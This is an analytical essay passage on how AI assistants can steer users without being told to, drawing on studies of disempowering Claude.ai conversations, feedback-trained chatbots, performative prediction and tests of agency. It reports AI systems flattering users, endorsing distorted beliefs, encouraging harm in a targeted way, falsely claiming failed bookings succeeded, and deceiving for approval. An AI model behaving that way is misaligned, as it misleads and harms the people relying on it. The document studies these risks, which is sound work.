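In the trial, researchers gave an agent a side to argue. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which nobody had done so, using about 1.5 million exchanges from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. A filter first removed purely technical conversations. The model Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe", and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. A privacy tool grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that no researcher read any individual user's chat.

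The study looked for "situational disempowerment". A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards, the study mainly rates a conversation's potential to have such an effect. For example, when a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease, the potential for distorting the user's view of reality is "none" if the assistant points out that many conditions share those symptoms, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without reservation.

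These are the approximate rates, which Anthropic gives in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

On these figures, most conversations do not seriously damage the requester's judgment. This is evidence for the defenders, and unlike the trial's evidence, it comes from ordinary use. Severe cases are rare, at 1 in 1,300 conversations, but that still means over a thousand in the sample alone.

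The rate of disempowerment potential also varied widely by subject. It was close to zero for software development and about 1.2 per cent for business and finance, where the saver's questions would probably fall. It was about 5.6 per cent for healthcare and wellness, 6.2 per cent for society and culture, and 9.5 per cent for relationships and lifestyle. So the risk is concentrated in personal questions, where users have most at stake and often can't check the assistant's answer in a reference book.

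The two studies count different things, so their figures of 86 per cent and 1 in 1,300 cannot be compared directly. Sharma and colleagues would probably have rated most of the analysts' sessions as harmless, since choosing yield per hectare distorts nobody's beliefs, and their filter might have removed such technical sessions anyway. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deference is not disempowerment, and neither is losing a skill. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. For the same reason, Oberman's driver would not count as disempowered, although he can no longer notice a wrong turn, which the initiation check requires him to do. The check could therefore be weakening widely even if the rate of disempowerment is low.

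#### Users who hand over the decision

Anthropic describes users who asked an AI assistant "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accepted the answer with little resistance. The assistant usually didn't pressure them. Some users presented speculative theories, which the assistant endorsed with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked for verdicts on a partner or relative, and the assistant told them the person was "toxic". It also wrote complete messages to partners and family members, and some users appear to have sent them as written.

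These cases fit neither side's account very well. The users did much of the steering themselves, whereas critics worry about a system that steers its user. Defenders emphasise that nothing happens until a person asks, and these users did ask, freely and often. But they were asking the assistant to make the judgments that the check expects users to make, and requiring a request can't protect people who ask for that.

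A small number of conversations showed signs that people had acted on what they read. The summaries draw on about 50 instances in which users seem to have acted on distorted beliefs, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. They also draw on another 50 in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write. Many of those who sent messages regretted it immediately. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition." Most of the people who acted on distorted beliefs showed no regret and kept those beliefs.

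Ratings followed the same pattern. Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgments or scripts, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, at least until users face the consequences. The support is weak because people who leave ratings are an unusual group, and because different users rated different conversations, whereas Oberman's model concerns how one person would rate the same answer at different levels of reliance.

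### Changes in what people want

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether people follow advice. The trial recorded which options analysts chose, and the experiments with wrong suggestions recorded which answers people gave. There is little evidence on the separate question of whether an assistant changes what people want.

The value judgment category in *Who's in Charge?* comes closest to measuring changes in what users value. Severe cases, at 1 in 2,100 conversations, are not much rarer than severe distortions of belief. But the rating describes a conversation in which a user hands a moral or personal judgment to the assistant, and doesn't record what the user valued before or after it. A woman who is told to put self-protection ahead of talking things through with her partner may change her priorities permanently, or she may already have had those priorities and wanted someone to back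 her up. Sharma and colleagues could see only single transcripts, which can't show which of these happened.

One of the analysts' choices, whether to measure a farm by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost, was also partly a judgment about what the cooperative should care about. Agreement with the agent was highest on this choice, which shows that the agent could settle a question of value for one report. Nobody tested whether the analysts still preferred the same measure the following week.

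### The decision to ask again

A person's control over whether an AI starts work depends on their reasons for returning to it, which researchers have hardly measured. In the trial, analysts could choose whether to use the agent only before they started, and eleven declined. The rest used it for one session on one task. The trial could therefore detect whether the agent influenced what they did with its answers, but not whether it influenced their decision to ask again.

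Some of the Claude.ai conversations suggest that the assistant's outputs may have influenced what users chose. In one group, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, sent them with few changes and returned at once for the next instruction, without learning to write their own. In another, users treated the assistant as a master or guru and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Severe signs of dependence, such as users saying they couldn't get through the day without the assistant, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200.

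Earlier answers may have taught the people in these cases to keep asking, as adviser C teaches the saver. But severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common than either, at about 1 in 300. A person in crisis has her own reasons to come back many times a day, and she might lean just as heavily on a friend or a helpline. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary the assistant's answers, follow the same people for weeks or months, and record how often they returned and what they asked for.

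The same gap affects the critics' argument about growing reliance. Oberman's weak version says that reliance rises over a relationship. Testing that takes at least two measurements of the same person, and the trial gives only one. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but this compares different users at different times. As Anthropic says, the mix of users may have changed, people may have grown more willing to discuss vulnerable subjects, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about ordinary failures, leaving other conversations as a larger share of those rated. There is good evidence that influence can be strong within an hour, but almost none about whether it then grows, levels off or fades as people discover the assistant's faults.

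A modest effect on how much someone wants to ask could matter more than a large effect on any single answer. The saver who followed adviser B 5 per cent of the time had a 46 per cent chance of buying the annuity if she asked monthly for a year. If something in the replies led her to ask twice a month, that chance would rise to 71 per cent, even though she would be just as sceptical of each answer.

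## How a system comes to steer its user without being told to

The analysts' agent argued for one side because the researchers told it to. Nobody told the assistant on Claude.ai to take a side, yet it sometimes confirmed users' theories or told them that a partner was "toxic". Karnofsky saw no reason for a system without goals to trick anyone, but such influence could come from at least three sources: training that rewards approval, forecasts that change the events they forecast, and instructions from the company that runs the system.

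### Training on approval

Developers often turn a language model into an assistant by collecting ratings of its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the highly rated kinds. Suppose the saver gives a thumbs up to a clear comparison of two annuities, and another to a reply that made her feel unable to compare annuities herself. Because the adjustment depends only on the ratings, it makes both kinds of reply more frequent, even though only the first helped her.

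Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, described the same problem in systems that recommend news. A recommender scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. The researchers simulated a news site where seeing a story increased a reader's interest in similar stories, and where readers who disliked the selection visited less often. They trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and ran others in groups of twenty. At regular intervals, a program replaced the least accurate fifth of each group with copies of the most accurate.

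The recommenders trained in groups became more accurate, but their readers' interests drifted faster and further. Readers would have drifted somewhat anyway, because stories in the simulation influenced their interests. Copying the highest-scoring recommenders added a reward for causing the drift, since a recommender that had already made its readers predictable scored better when the program compared them.

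#### A chatbot trained on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ratings could have a similar effect in conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and the researchers picked out those with especially good or bad ratings. They then used an algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, to make replies like the good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely. The new version held the next batch.

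Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and it began to encourage them. In another, the chatbot agreed with users' political views, however extreme. These cases are closer to pandering than to steering, because the users already had the urges and views that the chatbot endorsed.

The other two settings are better evidence of steering. In one, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. In the other, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they did not see the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

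At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users better judgment. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and gave such encouragement only to them, while advising the rest properly. This also happened when those users were not explicitly described as gullible.

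Some invented figures show why such a small group matters. Suppose that 98 per cent of users approve of frank advice 70 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent approve of frank advice 30 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time. Average approval is then

$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.692$$

if everyone gets frank advice, and

$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.704$$

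if the 2 per cent get encouragement instead. The gain is small, but it costs the chatbot no approval from anyone else. The same ability to adapt to each user that makes an assistant helpful also lets it treat a few people badly without lowering its overall ratings.

#### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

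The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of booking instead. That may be worse for the initiation check, because a traveller will eventually discover that her booking doesn't exist, but if the chatbot talks her out of the trip, she may believe she changed her mind on her own.

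The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so it shows what training can do with such feedback but not how many real people give it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations on Claude.ai received more thumbs up than average, which suggests that some real people do give such feedback. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

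The experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in a relationship. Williams and colleagues rewarded results over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. They therefore did not really test Oberman's prediction that a system which values later approval will build up reliance.

#### Replications on other models

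In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with eleven openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the researchers measured how much worse each model treated those users than it treated the rest.

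Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, where the correlation between a model's size and this difference in treatment was −0.84, but they were more harmful when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). The therapy instructions gave the model a therapist's role and described some users as vulnerable, which seems to have made larger models more cautious. In the advice setting, a model had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted validation, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers made the advice setting resemble the therapy setting in these respects, larger models were no longer more harmful.

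Earlier safety training gave some protection. Two models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The algorithm could reinforce only replies that a model already produced, so it had few harmful replies to reinforce in a model that rarely encouraged harm. However, the researchers couldn't predict from a model's initial answers how well this protection would hold. They also leave open whether the effects of size extend to frontier models, which are much larger than those tested.

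*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found a smaller effect. When 10 per cent of users were biased, a model's rate of deception rose from 26.94 to 30.51 per cent with one training method and from 27.93 to 31.10 per cent with another. Together, these results suggest that training on flawed feedback can make models worse in several settings, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and what users reward.

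#### Whether the chatbot needed a goal

Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved almost entirely well before this training, so the ratings were enough to select manipulative replies without any prior goal of manipulating people. When the researchers let a trained version write private notes before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice in them as good for the user, and quite often endorsed deceiving the user for that purpose. But a model's notes may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so they are weak evidence that it had an aim.

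The defenders can reply that Scientist AI would not be trained this way. That is consistent, but it offers no reassurance about ordinary assistants such as the saver's.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system can also influence people by telling them what it expects to happen. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also defeat itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that stops being the fastest because too many drivers follow the forecast.

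Suppose the saver asks her adviser how likely she is to buy an annuity this year, and either of two forecasts would be accurate once she heard it. If the adviser says 30 per cent, she treats the question as open, and her chance of buying is 30 per cent. If it says 95 per cent, she concludes that people in her position nearly always buy annuities, and her chance becomes 95 per cent.

A common way to score a forecast $p$ is by its squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If announcing $p$ makes the probability of the event equal to $p$, the expected error is

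$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The expected error is 0.21 for the 30 per cent forecast and 0.0475 for the 95 per cent forecast. Choosing the forecast with the lower error therefore means telling the saver 95 per cent, which makes her much more likely to buy an annuity. The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, rather than annuities as such. A forecast of 5 per cent would score just as well as 95 per cent if it also made itself true.

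Comparing the forecasts with what people later did wouldn't reveal this influence, because both forecasts are accurate. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study scoring rules that reward honest forecasts as long as the forecasts don't affect events. They prove that when forecasts do affect events, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

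A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the saver's actual chance of buying is

$$f(p) = 0.30 + 0.2\,(p - 0.30),$$

so that she moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the adviser announces. The only accurate forecast is 0.30, with an expected error of 0.21. If the adviser announces 0.233 instead, her chance falls to about 0.287. The forecast is now wrong, but the expected error falls slightly, to 0.207, because the outcome has become more predictable.

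Oesterheld and colleagues show that the right scoring rule can make this inaccuracy as small as one likes when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are more. Even with two outcomes, the rule would favour either the highest or the lowest of several accurate forecasts. Better scoring can therefore make an adviser more honest without removing the incentive to push the saver towards one outcome.

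### When training favours the predictable outcome

Training rewards this kind of influence only if it compares forecasts by the outcomes that each would bring about. Write $L(p,q)$ for the expected error of forecast $p$ when the event has probability $q$. Perdomo and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of successful forecast then becomes

$$\text{optimal: } p \text{ minimises } L(p, f(p)), \qquad \text{stable: } p \text{ minimises } L(p, q) \text{ with } q = f(p) \text{ held fixed}.$$

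In the saver's original example, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 are both stable. Once her chance of buying is 30 per cent, no forecast fits better than 0.30. But a search for the optimal forecast takes into account that the announcement changes her chance, so it selects 0.95 over 0.30.

Training on a fixed record of past events doesn't reward influence, because no forecast can change what has already happened. Retraining on new outcomes need not reward it either, if each update treats those outcomes as given. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable forecast, which can depend on the initial one.

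In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate if the newspaper published them. If each new forecast matches the chance of a run that the last one produced, a first forecast of 50 per cent leads down towards 10, while a first forecast of 70 per cent leads up towards 90. (These paths come from a calculation with their formula for how readers react.) The newspaper's forecasts may therefore make a run likely, even though the training never rewarded one.

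Developers reward influence if they choose between versions of a system by how accurate each is after release. Suppose a company tries two advisers on different savers, and one forecasts 30 per cent and the other 95. The second will have the lower error, so the company will keep it, even if training rewarded neither adviser for changing what people do.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple forecasting task. A learner forecast two numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to forecast at the next step. Learners with ordinary training almost never exploited this. They often did when the researchers trained large groups and repeatedly copied the best performers, although the measure of error was the same.

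The researchers mostly prevented this by moving learners between copies of the task, so that each learner's influence benefited whichever one came next. This didn't work well on the simulated news site. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete, so that each gains only what another loses. Making an event easier for everyone to predict then gives none of them an advantage. Predictors trained this way in a toy setting didn't learn to influence the outcome, even when they would otherwise have had an incentive to.

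#### The defenders' reply

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the defenders' most developed reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They agree that choosing between versions of a model by their errors after release would create pressure to steer the world. Their "consequence-invariant" training therefore excludes this kind of selection, along with any other reward for an answer's effects. The model can still predict the effects of its answers, and developers can record those effects as ordinary facts in the data for a later model.

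Bengio and colleagues also prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among those with any given level of training error and training does not happen to favour them. They argue that both conditions are plausible but do not test them on a working system. They also set out requirements for labelling the training data so that the model treats people's statements as things they said, not as facts, but they do not give a finished method for doing so.

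This seems a good answer to the worry that rewarding accuracy will create a motive to steer, but the forecasts can still influence people. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, Bengio and colleagues have a separate program choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. In the saver's case, a rule would decide whether she hears 30 or 95 per cent, and either answer would affect what she does. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between them, even if the system has no reason to prefer one.

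### Instructions from the operator

A company can also get its assistant to promote something by giving the chat model written instructions before a conversation starts. Users normally don't see these instructions. The user decides what to ask, but the instructions can make the answer serve the company's aim as well as the user's.

The computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin describe an experiment with advertising of this kind in an article republished by Inside Retail. They had 179 people do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one slipped undisclosed advertisements into its replies, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the second chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-tracking app without saying that the recommendation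 was sponsored.

Many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and some said they had completely "outsourced" them to it. Half of those who received labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 per cent worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred its replies and found them friendlier and more helpful. The article doesn't report the size of the effect on people's choices, so it is better evidence that people overlook such influence than of how strong the influence is.

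Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment better indicates its strength, because their agent's lean also came from hidden instructions. The 72-point effect on the analysts' choices shows what an operator could achieve this way, at least on close questions.

A system can steer its user without having a goal of its own. If it follows instructions well, it will promote whatever its operator tells it to, and making it more obedient to the operator may make the problem worse. When Tang and Shin wrote, OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT but had said that the ads would not alter its replies. That promise protects users from paid recommendations only as long as the company keeps it.

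The defenders can reply that the company is at fault and the tool only did what it was told. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument explicitly excludes people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish people who use AI to manipulate others from systems that manipulate without anyone intending it. Like the question of intent, this distinction matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but it doesn't restore the initiation check. Even if an honest predictor gave her only accurate probabilities, its operator could still choose which ones she sees.

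Operators can also build their aims into a model's training. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for sales, votes and attention, argues that the technology and incentives for rapidly adopting such systems already exist. This kind of training can also produce behaviour the operator did not ask for. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased its misaligned behaviour, which could include making things up. The reward favoured whatever methods changed beliefs most, honest or not.

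That study also found a way to improve both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness by guiding its choice of strategies, starting from a stronger model and including good conduct in the reward. An operator might therefore have a commercial reason to prefer honest persuasion. But a model trained this way could still be as one-sided as adviser B.

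## Whether a tool that steers its user is an agent

Margaryan calls AI a tool because it lacks forethought and intention, whereas Oberman thinks that anything optimized for approval has a goal. They could agree on every fact about a chat adviser and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they apply different tests of agency. Three tests that researchers have applied to machines require neither consciousness nor reflection. The first is whether attributing aims to a system helps predict its behaviour, the second is whether aims explain that behaviour better than a fixed rule does, and the third is whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had different effects.

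Four systems that act only through a person show how the tests differ: a printed route map, a forecaster that gives the saver accurate probabilities and thereby changes what she does, an adviser trained on approval, and an adviser whose operator has secretly instructed it to promote annuities.

### Predicting a system by its aims

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. Under the design stance, people assume that a thing will work as designed, which is how they know when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a player can predict that a chess computer won't take her knight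 because it would lose a rook by doing so.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. He considers the objection that a lectern would then qualify, since we could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing. The same is true of the printed map, so it doesn't qualify either.

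The design stance is usually enough for the forecaster too, because one can expect it to announce a probability that turns out to be right. But sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced, as both 30 and 95 per cent would for the saver. If the system reliably announced the forecast that made her easiest to predict, one could predict its choice by ascribing to it the aim of keeping its errors small, but not by assuming only that it gives accurate forecasts.

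The approval-trained adviser is a better candidate for agency. Bennett suggests in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that an aim is worth ascribing when it unifies behaviour that a mechanical description would not. An animal may respond to different sights and smells in different ways, but all of these responses are ways of looking for food. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot gave most users sound advice and encouraged a few to do harm. Ascribing to it the aim of saying what each user will rate highly predicts both of these opposite behaviours.

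Someone could likewise predict the secretly instructed adviser's replies by assuming that it aims to sell annuities. The operator, who knows about the instruction, can predict them without ascribing any aim. On Dennett's view, it doesn't follow that the adviser is an agent only for the saver, because how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to take it. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

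*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, holds that such accounts show at most "as-if" agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. But it also reports the objection that language models may answer different users inconsistently, which suggests that they lack stable beliefs and desires.

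It is also often hard in practice to tell what a model wants or believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains this by comparing models with animals. We can safely guess that a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from where it goes. With a language model we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs, and in a pure conversation it does nothing except talk. If an adviser tells the saver that annuities suit everyone, it may have a false belief about annuities or it may be trying to sell them, and it would say the same thing in either case.

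### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the device descriptions and the agent descriptions, each averaged over many possibilities, give to the observed outputs. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

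$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it moved along the walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a desire to avoid walls did. An agent need not be efficient, since the triangle still counted as one when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

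An agent also doesn't have to plan. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. By the same reasoning, the approval-trained adviser and the secretly instructed one probably count as agents, even if neither looks beyond its next reply. Someone who saw the instructed adviser promote annuities for one company and shares for another might conclude that its goal was to follow instructions.

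The map is a device, since it gives every reader the same output. The forecaster is harder to classify. Suppose it answers ten questions, each with two forecasts that would come true if announced, and always announces the one closer to certainty, which has the lower expected error. A forecaster that picked at random would do this with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001, while an agent that chose the forecast with the lower expected error nine times in ten would do it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

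A device with the rule "announce the forecast closer to certainty" would produce the same ten answers, so they are weaker evidence of an aim than they seem. The expected error of an accurate forecast always falls as the forecast gets closer to certainty, so the rule and the aim always lead to the same choice. Orseau and colleagues say something similar about thermostats. Describing a thermostat as following a rule is about as simple as describing it as pursuing a temperature.

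### Asking whether the system would have adapted

Orseau and colleagues' test is based only on what a system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the test may therefore classify a system as an agent when it was only lucky. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent. They also point out that the test works poorly when there are very few possible behaviours, because a rule for a single yes-or-no choice is already as short as any goal.

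Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, while the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

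$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

The experimenter has to change how the world works over many trials, which Kenton and colleagues call intervening on a mechanism. If she moved the cheese only once, after the mouse had finished learning, it would have no way of knowing and would go right as usual. Write $\tilde D$ for the mouse's rule for choosing and $\tilde U$ for the mechanism that determines whether it gets cheese. The first requirement is that, for some pair of settings $u$ and $u'$,

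$$P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = u)) \neq P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = u')),$$

with every other mechanism held fixed. In words, changing where the cheese tends to be must change how the mouse chooses.

The second requirement is that this response disappears when the choice no longer has any effect. The experimenter could carry the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chose. If the mouse's choices still followed the cheese, perhaps because it always turned towards the smell, it would not be choosing in order to get the cheese.

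A similar change to the setup separates ends from means. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The location of the cheese passes the corresponding test, so Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels getting the cheese as the goal.

We can call a system that passes this test a functional agent. The test does not refer to the system's interface, so a system that only prints text can pass. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. They assume that every agent always responds optimally and that the experimenter can change each mechanism in a way the agents can learn about, but real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

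#### The deployed model or its training

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy is frozen and will not adapt, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different one. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

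*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out that process and proposes a test based only on whether a machine's internal states fit a consistent story about beliefs and goals. Even a machine with no outputs can pass, in which case its "actions" exist only in the interpretation. A related paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent. Such a test may reveal something about how a machine works, but passing it doesn't imply that the machine influences anyone.

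Whether the approval-trained adviser is an agent depends largely on whether its training process is counted as part of it. If savers began giving flattering replies a thumbs down and the company retrained the adviser on the new ratings, it would become franker. The adviser and its training together are therefore a functional agent that pursues approval. But the copy already in use has fixed parameters, so it might go on flattering people despite the new ratings.

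However, a chat model, unlike a thermostat, can be told about a change. An experimenter could tell the deployed adviser that this saver gives low ratings to praise. If the adviser stopped praising the saver, it would meet the first requirement. The experimenter could then repeat the test after telling the adviser that nobody would rate the conversation. If the saver's tastes no longer affected its replies, the adviser would seem to have been adapting for the sake of the rating. Passing both parts would be evidence that the deployed model was itself a functional agent. A model that stopped praising the saver in both cases might simply be trying to be considerate.

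Williams and colleagues' chatbot had already learned to recognise users who would reward harmful advice. That alone does not pass the test, because a thermostat also responds differently to different temperatures while following one fixed rule. But if an investigator treats a user's gullibility as part of how replies affect the world, instead of as an input, the same behaviour looks like adaptation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes.

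#### A recommender that learns from a model of its users

One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is similar to the adviser. An earlier paper proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for the user's real clicks. The recommender would then seem to gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the model's predictions are based on the opinions the user started with.

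Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. Developers commonly build such models from records of past users' behavior. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the predicted clicks and what the recommender learned to show. They conclude that such a recommender can be said to influence people in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram of the system seemed to rule this out. Similarly, training the saver's adviser on simulated approval would not necessarily remove the aim, because real savers' reactions could still shape the simulation.

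#### Tracking an outcome or choosing it

By this test, a forecaster trained on a fixed record of the past doesn't adapt to its influence on people. The system made up of a forecaster and a process that selects for low error after release does. A forecaster that developers repeatedly retrain on new outcomes is harder to judge, because its forecasts also change when people's reactions change, but nothing rewards it for steering people.

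A more specific experiment could separate these last two. Suppose a forecast of 95 per cent no longer came true and high forecasts settled at 60 per cent instead, while a forecast of 30 per cent still came true. The retrained forecaster would follow the outcomes down to 60 per cent, because it tracks what the saver does. Selection for low error would favour 30 per cent, because its expected error is 0.21, compared with 0.24 for 60 per cent, and so would produce a forecaster that chooses between the things she might do.

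### Where the tests disagree

None of the three papers considers these four systems, so the table gives the verdicts that their tests seem to imply.

| System | Do aims help to predict it? | Agent or device? | Would it have adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed map | No | Device | No, though its publisher might print a new one |
| Accurate forecaster | Only if it reliably picks the surest of several accurate forecasts | Device, or undecided if it does that | Not to its influence, if its training data are fixed; yes, together with selection on errors after release |
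| Adviser trained on approval | Yes, if they also predict its replies to new users | Probably an agent | Yes, together with its training; the deployed model only if it adapts when told of a change |
| Adviser with a hidden instruction | Yes | Probably an agent | Yes, together with its operator; the model alone perhaps, in how it argues |

The tests differ most clearly on an approval-trained adviser that can no longer learn. Its replies still fit the aim of winning approval, so it passes the first two tests, but it would keep giving those replies after they stopped winning approval.

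Under the third test, both the operator and the model could adapt in the case of the adviser with a hidden instruction. The operator would rewrite the instruction if the commission moved from annuities to investment funds. The model might also change its methods. If it learned that the saver distrusted guarantees, it could look for another argument for the annuity, which a model that only recited a sales script would not do.

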